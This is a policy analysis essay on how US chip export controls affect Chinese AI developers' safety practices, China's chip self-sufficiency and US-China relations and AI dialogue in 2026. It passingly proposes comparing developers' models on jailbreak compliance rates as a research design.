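The leaked DeepSeek transcript suggests that a company can neglect safety even when it isn't in a hurry. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of human-level AI never came up in four hours of discussion. Liang described researchers who rarely work overtime and spend at least half their time on projects they choose themselves, provided compute is available. He was trying to impress investors and may have made DeepSeek sound calmer than it is. But if his description is roughly right, DeepSeek's researchers have time for safety work and the company hasn't made it a priority. That doesn't fit the critics' view of a developer that neglects safety because it has fallen behind.

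Domestic rules also direct effort elsewhere, because a company that must satisfy officials about political content will build filters for that first. This may be changing. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 2026 Chinese standards report that proposed standards for testing AI agents and included limits on how much they may do on their own. The report dealt mainly with practical problems such as data leaks, however.

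Chinese developers have also had less reason to look for dangerous capabilities, because their models reached those capabilities later than American models did. A company six months behind can see that a similar American model has caused no disaster. The events of 2026 fit this explanation fairly well. In August, Concordia AI reported that its measures of frontier risk had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Soon afterwards, Z.ai and Moonshot became more cautious about releases and hacking, even though their chips were still scarce.

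### A study that could isolate scarcity

None of this evidence separates the effect of scarce chips from the other causes, but the November 2026 rule on rented chips may make that possible. The rule should hurt Moonshot, which prefers to rent chips abroad, more than other Chinese developers, while all of them face the same Chinese regulators. Most of the effect should come after mid-February 2027 because the rule has a 90-day grace period.

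Researchers could test each developer's current model now and its next one in 2027, using the same dangerous requests and jailbreaks on their own servers, and compare the changes. Suppose the compliance rate of Moonshot's models rose from 40% to 45%, while the rate for other developers' models fell from 40% to 30%. The shortage would then be associated with a difference of 15 percentage points. Training a model to refuse takes little compute, so the researchers should also ask the companies for stronger evidence, such as how many days they tested each model and what share of their compute went to monitoring and alignment research.

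Even this study would have weaknesses. Moonshot is only one company, and it is reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, which might make it more careful regardless of its chip supply. Better American defences against distillation could also affect some developers more than others. Insiders expect Moonshot's next large model to come out half a year late, and its staff might use the delay for testing, in which case the shortage would improve the company's safety record.

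## Do the controls speed up an independent Chinese chip industry?

China's shortage of compute will last only until Chinese factories can make enough chips to end it. Critics of the controls argue that they end the shortage sooner, because Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain the customers that Nvidia used to serve. If so, the United States would be using up its power to shape Chinese AI by granting or withholding technology China can't make itself. Supporters reply that China was trying to replace American chips anyway, and would have got further if it could have bought the best chipmaking machines.

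Self-sufficiency here means China can make the AI chips it needs without foreign designs, factories, memory or machines. Its chips don't have to be as good as Nvidia's, so China could become self-sufficient and still have far less compute than the United States.

### From design to software

Chinese companies are better at designing AI chips than at making them. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations a second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 does nearly seven times as many as the 950. Huawei compensates by linking thousands of chips into one system. Alibaba has a chip unit, T-Head, and in September its chief executive called the new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Tom's Hardware's *China's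 homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* likens an earlier Alibaba chip, the Zhenwu 810E, to Nvidia's H20, but reports that the 810E's memory delivers data less than a quarter as fast.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures most of these designs. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its latest generation. Huawei can make its chips larger to compensate, but a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a factory that makes 70% of its small phone chips without defects would make only 12% without defects if each chip were about six times as large.

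Estimates of SMIC's spare capacity differ. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites an analyst who says SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers (the discs from which factories cut chips) a month in 2026, and that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend processors. Both could be right, because SMIC also makes phone chips and could use more of its production lines for Huawei's AI chips.

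SMIC can't match TSMC's density mainly because it can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. With older machines, it has to print a layer in several passes to get fine detail, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest bottleneck for now. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is only beginning to mass-produce it. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China one generation behind in this kind of memory, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. About 510,000 would use foreign memory that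 Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, 750,000 would use a slower kind of memory, and only 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

The last step is software, which divides the work among chips and keeps them busy. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at that but were still struggling with training. DeepSeek has since published the code it uses to serve customers on Ascend chips. *DeepSeek teams up with Huawei*, in the state newspaper Global Times, claims that the result matches leading Western performance but gives no figures.

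### Huawei's output and Chinese demand

The figures Anthropic cited for Huawei's output, 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, come from the generous case in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. That case assumes Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026, twice as many as in the middle case. Epoch AI later forecast that Huawei would make 1.5 million, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia would produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s.

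Bernstein Research and Morgan Stanley both expect Chinese suppliers to win most of the Chinese market. Forkast reports that Bernstein expects their share to rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, and Chinese production capacity to exceed demand by 2028. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86% of a $67 billion market in 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

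| Forecast | What it measures | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | Under 3% | 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, generous case | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | Under 4% | Not given |
| Epoch AI, only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | About 0.5% | About 1% in 2028 |
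| Bernstein | Chinese suppliers' share of the Chinese market | Not given | 55% in 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley | Chinese suppliers' share of the Chinese market | Not given | 86% in 2030 |

These forecasts mostly don't conflict, because the Chinese market is small compared with Nvidia's worldwide output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, so all Chinese chipmakers would produce the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026. If Chinese buyers acquired the equivalent of 1.3 million in total, Chinese chipmakers would have 85% of the Chinese market while producing less than 5% as much as Nvidia. Similarly, 86% of $67 billion is about $58 billion, less than a tenth of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on computing this year.

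Chinese companies' market share can also rise without their making more chips. They delivered 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, or 41%, and Nvidia delivered about 2.2 million, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Without Nvidia's sales, the same Chinese chips would have been 92% of the market, but Chinese developers would have had less than half as many chips.

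Bernstein's forecast for 2028 is harder to reconcile with the others. Chinese production could exceed what buyers order at the going price but still fall short of what developers would use if they could get it. The forecast may also count processors that lack the memory they need. With year-long waits for chips at the end of 2026, the shortage would have to end quickly for production to exceed even orders by 2028.

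China's outlook improves after 2028. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory chips, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but four to seven times the roughly 2.7 million that ChinaTalk estimates China has today. China could then train very large models without American chips, though it would still be far behind in total compute.

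### Who started the push

Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and featured chips prominently in Made in China 2025, an industrial plan it announced in 2015. Both came well before the October 2022 controls, so those controls can't have created China's ambition to build its own chip industry.

But a subsidy doesn't give a chipmaker customers. Nvidia claims to have had 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. Chinese developers who could buy its chips had little reason to struggle with Huawei's CANN software. Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá* reports later IDC figures of 34% for Nvidia and 28% for Huawei. In May 2026, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, according to Forkast.

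Company budgets give the clearest evidence that American rules drive some of this. After the November rule on rented chips, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began to move part of their 2027 Nvidia spending to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent had budgeted at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) for Nvidia chips and may redirect up to half of that budget. Not all the spending Nvidia loses will reach Huawei and its Chinese rivals, though. Insiders expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow because Chinese factories can't fill the orders.

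Beijing has also shut Nvidia out by urging companies to use Chinese chips and holding back imports. McGuire argued in December 2025 that Beijing had almost certainly refused the weaker H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered the H200, and Beijing held back most of those too. It may have been waiting for Blackwell chips, but it is now at least as plausible that it was protecting Huawei's market.

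Even so, Beijing may be protecting that market because of the controls. A government that expects to lose access to foreign chips has a reason to build up a domestic supplier first. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that he and his colleagues would rather see the American curbs "as giving us a window period to grow ourselves". Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* likewise claims that the controls accelerated China's efforts. Chinese officials and state media have an interest in persuading Washington that its policy backfires, so the budgets are better evidence than these statements. The controls probably made an existing plan more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers more customers.

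### Studies of Chinese firms

Economists have measured how Chinese firms responded to American restrictions, but have not yet isolated the effect of the 2022 chip controls. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 rule on goods with possible military uses. The Commerce Department proposed restricting 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after the rule.

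The affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90% relative to the comparison group. Their spending on research and development rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications in related technologies rose by 361%. The suppliers' response matters most for chips, because those suppliers were in the position Huawei is in now.

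These effects are large, but a firm can patent an idea without being able to make a product from it. The affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign sellers didn't make up the loss. The patents don't show how much of it Chinese suppliers made up. The department considered military usefulness and foreign availability when it dropped products, so the two groups of firms may have differed in other ways. The current controls also cover many of the machines that a chipmaker needs to turn an idea into a product.

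*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to study firms on a blacklist called the Entity List. Sellers need a licence to export nearly anything to a listed firm. Relative to comparable firms, listed firms' revenue fell by 58%, their assets by 36% and their employment by 33%. Their solvency did not change significantly, which suggests that most will survive. Albertson and colleagues can't see whether listed firms moved business into new companies, so the whole industry may have lost less than these figures imply. They also cite several studies in which listing led firms to do more research and apply for more patents, so a listed firm can apparently shrink and still put more effort into replacing what it can't buy.

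A Chinese firm cut off from American suppliers may find domestic replacements quickly. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions have real costs for U.S. companies, report finds* summarises research finding that targeted Chinese firms soon formed relationships with domestic suppliers, and that the average affected American supplier lost $857 million in market value.

Some evidence suggests that the controls may instead slow Chinese innovation. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in restricted and unrestricted fields. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields, which may leave Chinese engineers with less foreign work to learn from. The study also suggests that Chinese companies aiming at the American market had less reason to innovate as that market shrank, so they applied for fewer patents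 abroad.

### Withholding chips and withholding machines

Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so the extra demand that export controls create will add few Chinese chips in 2027. That demand can still raise prices and profits, which pay for new factories later. SMIC's third-quarter net profit more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, according to Global Times, though the worldwide AI boom would probably have raised it even without controls.

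Denying China chips may help Huawei's software sooner than it helps Huawei's chip production. Each developer that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips finds faults in CANN, the chips' software, and fixing them makes the chips more attractive to the next developer. Epoch AI thinks this process has only just started, because Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Selling them Nvidia's H200s would probably slow CANN's progress more than it would reduce the number of chips Huawei makes.

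Controls on chipmaking machines mostly slow the industry down. McGuire blames them for SMIC's failure to get past the 7-nanometre generation of chips, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Without them, Huawei could use the extra demand to expand much faster. The restriction on high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output now, but it also helps China's memory industry by guaranteeing CXMT a buyer. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the number of wafers it uses for this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028, according to Epoch AI.

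Withholding chipmaking machines from China also creates a market for Chinese ones. The Republic of Agora (2024) describes Chinese chipmakers replacing American technology with products from domestic firms and from countries such as Japan, Israel and South Korea, partly because they expected new US controls. But a replacement for the best lithography machines is still years away, so on present evidence machine controls delay self-sufficiency more than they encourage it.

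Gaps in the machine controls affect where Chinese engineers put their effort. Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits, which would roughly double the number of transistors in a given area without better lithography. It doesn't expect to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030. The controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. One of the main suppliers, the Dutch company Besi, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Washington could try to close this gap, but that would send customers to the Chinese toolmaker Naura, which unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026.

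This evidence gives some support to selling China chips while withholding chipmaking machines, at least as a way to delay self-sufficiency. But China would have much more compute in the meantime. McGuire estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Someone who expects dangerous AI before then has little reason to favor this policy.

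### What the United States would lose

While China depends on American chips, Washington can attach conditions to them. It could refuse to supply data centres above a certain size, or require chips to report their location, as the Chip Security Act would. Washington can impose these limits without Beijing's agreement because Nvidia and AMD must obey American law. Once China can make enough chips of its own, any limit on Chinese training runs will require Beijing's consent. If the limit relies on checks built into the chips, Huawei and other Chinese makers will also have to include them, in a form that other countries can trust.

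Other governments that dislike Washington's conditions could also leave the American system and buy AI chips from Huawei if it began exporting them on a large scale. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company has no plans to do so because it can't meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Liu and colleagues warn that innovation caused by export controls may erode leverage and give both sides more reason to separate their economies.

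Washington would probably lose its leverage gradually. If China no longer needed Nvidia, it would still need foreign lithography machines, and people to service them, for some years. An agreement to limit AI could also survive Chinese self-sufficiency if Beijing let inspectors count the chips leaving its factories. But Washington could no longer impose limits without Beijing's agreement, and it would have one less thing to offer in return for inspections.

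However, selling chips to keep China dependent makes AI safer only if an American government eventually uses that leverage to ask for concessions on AI safety, which Trump did not do when he approved the H200. The leverage also covers only future sales. The 3 million H200s McGuire describes would more than double China's current compute, and Washington couldn't take them back if talks failed.

Selling chips to China might not stop it from replacing them, either. Brookings expects that the sales it proposes would weaken China's incentive to develop its own chips. When the US licensed sales of the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out. That wasn't a fair test of the Brookings prediction, because the offer followed three years of bans and sudden reversals, and Nvidia stopped shipping within a year. A steady supply from the start might have kept Chinese companies dependent for longer, but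 by 2026 Beijing had good reason to doubt that any supply would last.

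## Does denial restrain China or provoke it?

Beijing's doubts about American supply could affect its wider behavior as well as which chips it buys. If it thinks the United States is holding China down, it may retaliate, speed up its own AI development and refuse to discuss safety. Or it may make concessions because it has learned that the United States won't. Each side's moves since October 2022 give some evidence of which has happened.

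### Spirals and deterrence

The political scientist Robert Jervis described both possibilities in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each takes steps to protect itself and assumes the other can see that those steps are defensive. When the other responds in kind, the first state concludes that its rival must be hostile, since it thinks the rival had nothing to fear. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and treats any concession as a sign of weakness.

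A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare points out that the spiral and deterrence models have the same structure, since both explain war by a government's mistaken belief that its policy would win compliance. The mistake is threatening a frightened state in the spiral model and conciliating an ambitious one in the deterrence model. Notes at adambrown.info on a later Jervis article pair the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second.

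Spirals come from what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation under the security dilemma*). The dilemma is mild when defending is easier than attacking and defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, protects its owner but can't be used to invade another state. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier and states can't tell the two kinds of preparation apart.

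Charles Glaser refined this account in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). He treats the security dilemma as the rational basis of the spiral model, so two governments can end up in a spiral without either making a mistake, just because they are unsure of each other's motives. Glaser also separates states that want only security from greedy ones, which would expand even if they were safe. A state can be both greedy and frightened, and a firm policy may then discourage its ambitions while adding to its fears. Evidence that the controls provoke Beijing therefore wouldn't prove that they fail to restrain it.

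Jervis advised people debating policy to ask what the adversary might do that would bear on their view, in a passage quoted by the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study guide. The table below roughly summarizes the models' predictions for chip denial. Its last row covers the possibility that China is carrying out plans it would have followed anyway.

| | After a denial measure | After a concession |
|---|---|---|
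| Spiral model | China retaliates, hurries and talks less | China concedes something too and talks more |
| Deterrence model | China gives ground | China takes the concession and demands more |
| China follows its own plans | Little changes | Little changes |

Chip controls are an odd kind of deterrent, however. A deterrent threat is carried out only if a rival does what it was warned against, whereas the chip controls apply whatever China does. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, but only because they would no longer be the most advanced. Beijing could do nothing to earn them sooner. The controls can still restrain Chinese developers by leaving them short of compute, whether or not anyone in Beijing changes their mind.

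### The same rule in two capitals

The US Commerce Department said the November 2026 rule on rented chips would bring safeguards on remote access closer to the existing controls on shipments, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Seen this way, the rule is defensive because the United States is only keeping American technology from a rival's army.

To Beijing, the same rule looks like an attempt to control other countries' trade with China. A data centre in Malaysia may now need American permission to serve a large Chinese customer. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that, in the five countries the rule names, qualifying chip shipments to companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", a hostile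 but fairly accurate description.

American politicians also describe the aim more broadly than the Commerce Department does. Representative John Moolenaar praised the rule for protecting America's leadership in the race for superintelligence. In September, Trump said the United States was "leading China by a lot and we're going to keep it that way", according to CBS News. A Chinese official who concludes from these remarks that the controls are meant to keep China behind is reading them correctly. That inference is closer to Glaser's version of the spiral than to one that depends on misperception.

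AI chips also do badly on both of Jervis's conditions. The same processors can be used to plan a drone attack, run a hospital's software or test a model's safeguards, so Washington can't block only military uses and Beijing can't prove it wants the chips only for non-military ones. Whether attack has the advantage depends on how AI develops. If a temporary lead can become a lasting one, as Dario Amodei suggested in 2025, then coming second is very dangerous and both sides have reason to rush. If AI changes armies slowly, as Jeffrey Ding expects, China would have time to respond to an American advantage, and the dilemma would be milder.

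China describes its own export controls much as Washington describes its own. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, said that China's restrictions on minerals safeguard national security and help prevent instability.

The spiral depends on Beijing taking the controls as evidence of what America intends. That link may be weak, because many observers attribute the November rule to a quarrel in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict chips, and the rule was then written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that domestic pressure and struggles between departments were behind it. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks Chinese officials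 see these divisions as a reason to stay close to Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If they believe Trump is holding back the hawks, they can infer less about his intentions from another restriction.

### Moves and countermoves

China's response to the first controls, imposed in October 2022, was mild. It complained to the World Trade Organization that December, and from August 2023 it required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. Its later responses were harsher.

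| American move | What China did |
|---|---|
| October 2022: first chip controls | Complained to the World Trade Organization |
| December 2024: wider controls on chips and chipmaking | Banned exports of several minerals to the United States |
| April 2025: worldwide tariffs | Restricted exports of seven rare earths |
| July 2025: H20 sales allowed again | Discouraged purchases |
| September 2025: restrictions extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Announced sweeping rare-earth controls |
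| October 2025: that extension paused | Paused the new rare-earth controls |
| December 2025: H200 sales approved | Held back imports |
| November 2026: licences for rented chips | Threatened countermeasures, then kept the minerals ban suspended |

China's two clearest retaliations for export controls came in December 2024 and October 2025. The first was a ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter checks on graphite. Observers widely saw it as an answer to the Biden administration's new chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The second was a broader set of rare-earth controls, announced a month after the United States extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of restricted companies. Between 2022 and 2025, Beijing went from a legal complaint to measures that could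 stop American factories, as the spiral model predicts.

The other rare-earth measure is weaker evidence that chip controls provoke China. Beijing imposed it in April 2025, as Trump announced tariffs on much of the world, and might have done so even without the chip controls. Counting every Chinese countermeasure as a response to the controls would overestimate how provocative they are.

Both models can explain the truce of October 2025. The Diplomat reports that China paused its latest rare-earth controls for a year while the United States paused the expansion of its export blacklist and lowered tariffs. Under the spiral model, these were two worried governments reassuring each other. The deterrence model also fits, but with China deterring the United States. Chinese mineral controls helped force Washington to back down, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals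 ban to maintain truce* (2026). Beijing may have concluded that retaliation works, which would give it a reason to retaliate again.

The truce also left the main chip controls in place. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that Trump and Xi had not specifically discussed Blackwell chips. Beijing was evidently willing to settle a trade war without first getting those chips.

### Concessions on chips

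Trump's two relaxations of the controls, on the H20 and the H200, are the closest thing to a test of how China responds to concessions. Neither led to an obvious Chinese concession, and Beijing discouraged or held back purchases both times. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent spoke in November 2026 of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China built up its own chips.

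This counts against the idea that selling chips to China wins goodwill. It also doesn't fit the deterrence model, which predicts that an ambitious rival will take the chips and ask for better ones. Beijing may have been holding out for better chips, as Chris McGuire argued about the H20. But China was protecting its own chip industry, so its behaviour fits the table's last row at least as well.

The relaxations were also a poor test of whether reassurance works. A concession shows peaceful intentions only if a hostile government would be unwilling to make it. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) argues that states may need to make large concessions to show benign motives, and that they often can't do so without endangering themselves. Washington gave up little by selling an older chip and keeping a quarter of the proceeds. A government determined to keep China behind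 could have done the same, so Beijing learned almost nothing about American motives from the sale.

In the bargain of October 2025, by contrast, the United States suspended a specific rule, China suspended a specific response, and both pauses were still in place more than a year later. On this limited evidence, Beijing reciprocates negotiated concessions but not unilateral ones. That gives some support to the case for offering chips only as part of an agreement on AI.

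### What followed the rule of November 2026

On 17 November, a day after the United States announced the rule on rented chips, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The rule took effect two days later, as Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen.

Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the December 2024 minerals ban expire on 27 November, which would have brought the ban back. The effect could have been serious, because the US government estimates that China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025. Instead, on 24 November, the ministry extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported. Zhou Mi called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

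This is the clearest evidence in the sequence against a simple spiral of escalation. The United States had just tightened its controls, and China had threatened to respond and could easily have done so strongly. But this doesn't show that the new rule restrained Beijing, because China conceded nothing on AI and kept in force a separate ban on exports to American military users.

Beijing had other reasons to wait. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, and restoring the ban would have put the trade truce at risk. Trump had just helped Jensen Huang, an opponent of strict chip controls, get his job back at Nvidia. The rule had hardly begun to hurt, because its 90-day grace period had just started.

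The earlier suspension of the minerals ban lasted a year, but the extension adds only two months. The new date mainly brings the ban roughly into line with the two governments' wider truce, which they had already agreed in September to extend by two months. The short extension is therefore not good evidence of a warning about chips.

Analysts disagree about how long the calm will last. James Chen of Tamkang University told CNA that Beijing has prepared for the worst but would rather keep a low profile and wait for Washington's next move. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more tit-for-tat once the new Congress meets in January, with China again restricting rare earth exports. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit thinks the Match Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking machines, is likely to be a "pretty big red line". If he is right, machine controls may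 provoke China more than any other kind of denial, as well as doing the most to delay its self-sufficiency.

### Talks that went ahead anyway

The two governments talked about AI more in 2026 than in any earlier year of the controls, despite critics' fear that denial makes Beijing unwilling to cooperate on safety. At the Beijing summit in May, they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

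Both sides kept the chip dispute separate from the September talks. Huxiu's commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) reports that Greer ruled out discussing export controls there. It adds that American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation on 8 September, and that Beijing answered the charge but still attended.

Fear of an accident may explain this better than anything Washington did about chips. Huxiu retells a CNN report that in the spring of 2026 an AI chatbot used by American military analysts wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst found the mistake. CNN published the story two days before the September negotiations began. Neither government has connected the two events, and Huxiu infers the link from the dates. But two governments that distrust each other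 would have reason to want a way to discuss an error like that.

Supporters of the controls could claim the channel as evidence that a strong American position gets Beijing to negotiate. In September a foreign reporter suggested to Guo that the mechanism seemed closer to the narrow arrangement for safety and warnings that the Americans wanted than to the broad international scheme China had favoured. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main forum and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). His answer is consistent with the supporters' claim, but it doesn't suggest that a shortage of chips changed China's position. At the same summit, Trump gave the American lead as a reason to share less.

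The US-China AI dialogue has produced little so far. Huxiu describes the incident channel as still a concept, with no agreement on who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. The channel's scope and operation were still unclear after the November summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent had more ambitious plans. He said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The next round was scheduled for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

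The November understanding on military AI should be treated with similar caution. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua's version is weaker, as Rediff (2026) points out. It says Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. No written statement from the summit included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The idea was not new either, since Xi and President Biden had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

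Military talks are a better comparison. Chinese and US officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea, just after the chip rule came out, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Beijing had cancelled these talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. So China does sometimes punish Washington by refusing to discuss safety, but it hasn't treated the chip controls as seriously as a dispute over Taiwan.

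The chip dispute could still spoil the AI talks. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks serious talks on AI safety have probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Chinese officials see an internal fight in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to". If she is right, the way Washington makes the controls harms the talks more than the controls themselves do.

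### Speed and caution

A Chinese ban on gallium exports hurts American manufacturers, but it doesn't make a Chinese AI system more likely to escape its developers' control. Denying China chips affects that danger only if it changes how fast or how carefully Chinese developers work. Denial could also raise Beijing's enmity, as the race models define it, but trade retaliation is a poor measure of enmity in that sense.

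The evidence mostly suggests that the controls delay Chinese developers, at least on the next large models from Z.ai and Moonshot. China's spending on its own chips may let its developers go faster in the 2030s, but Beijing hasn't started the kind of national superintelligence project that a government in a desperate race might start.

China hasn't obviously become less cautious about AI either. Its AI regulator and several of its developers had become more careful by the autumn of 2026, after almost four years of controls, probably because Chinese models had become more capable. They might have been even more careful without the controls, but the spiral model gives no reason to expect them to become more careful while the restrictions were being tightened.

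Chinese experts resist slowing AI development. The sia.ru article *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* reports that Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong in early December that development came first. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argued that evidence and market conditions should set the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he also suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation.

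Gao and Gong were responding to recent calls for caution from Amodei and Sam Altman, not to the chip controls. American officials and some American companies also oppose a slowdown, so the controls aren't needed to explain why Gao and Gong do. The controls may still strengthen Gong's suspicion. Amodei wants developers to slow down and also wants China to have fewer chips, and a Chinese listener could easily conclude that the first goal serves the second. If so, the controls make it harder for Americans to persuade China to slow down, even if they don't make China speed up.

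Better evidence should emerge in early 2027, when the trade truce ends (10 January), followed by the suspension of the minerals ban (27 January) and the grace period for existing data centres (17 February). If Beijing restores the ban but continues the AI talks, it will have retaliated through trade, as it did in 2024. If it leaves the AI talks because of chips, or relaxes safety requirements so that Chinese developers can make up for lost time, critics of the controls will have evidence they have lacked so far.

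## What Cold War technology controls did to the Soviet Union and the arms race

It will take years to learn how denying China technology changes Beijing's behaviour, but the United States also tried this against the Soviet Union, and that contest is over. Between 1949 and 1994, Washington and its allies coordinated their restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Michael Mastanduno, a political scientist whose *Economic Containment* (1992) covers the committee's history, describes it in *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (Texas National Security Review, 2025) as an "institutionalized attempt to keep militarily sensitive technologies away" from the Soviet bloc.

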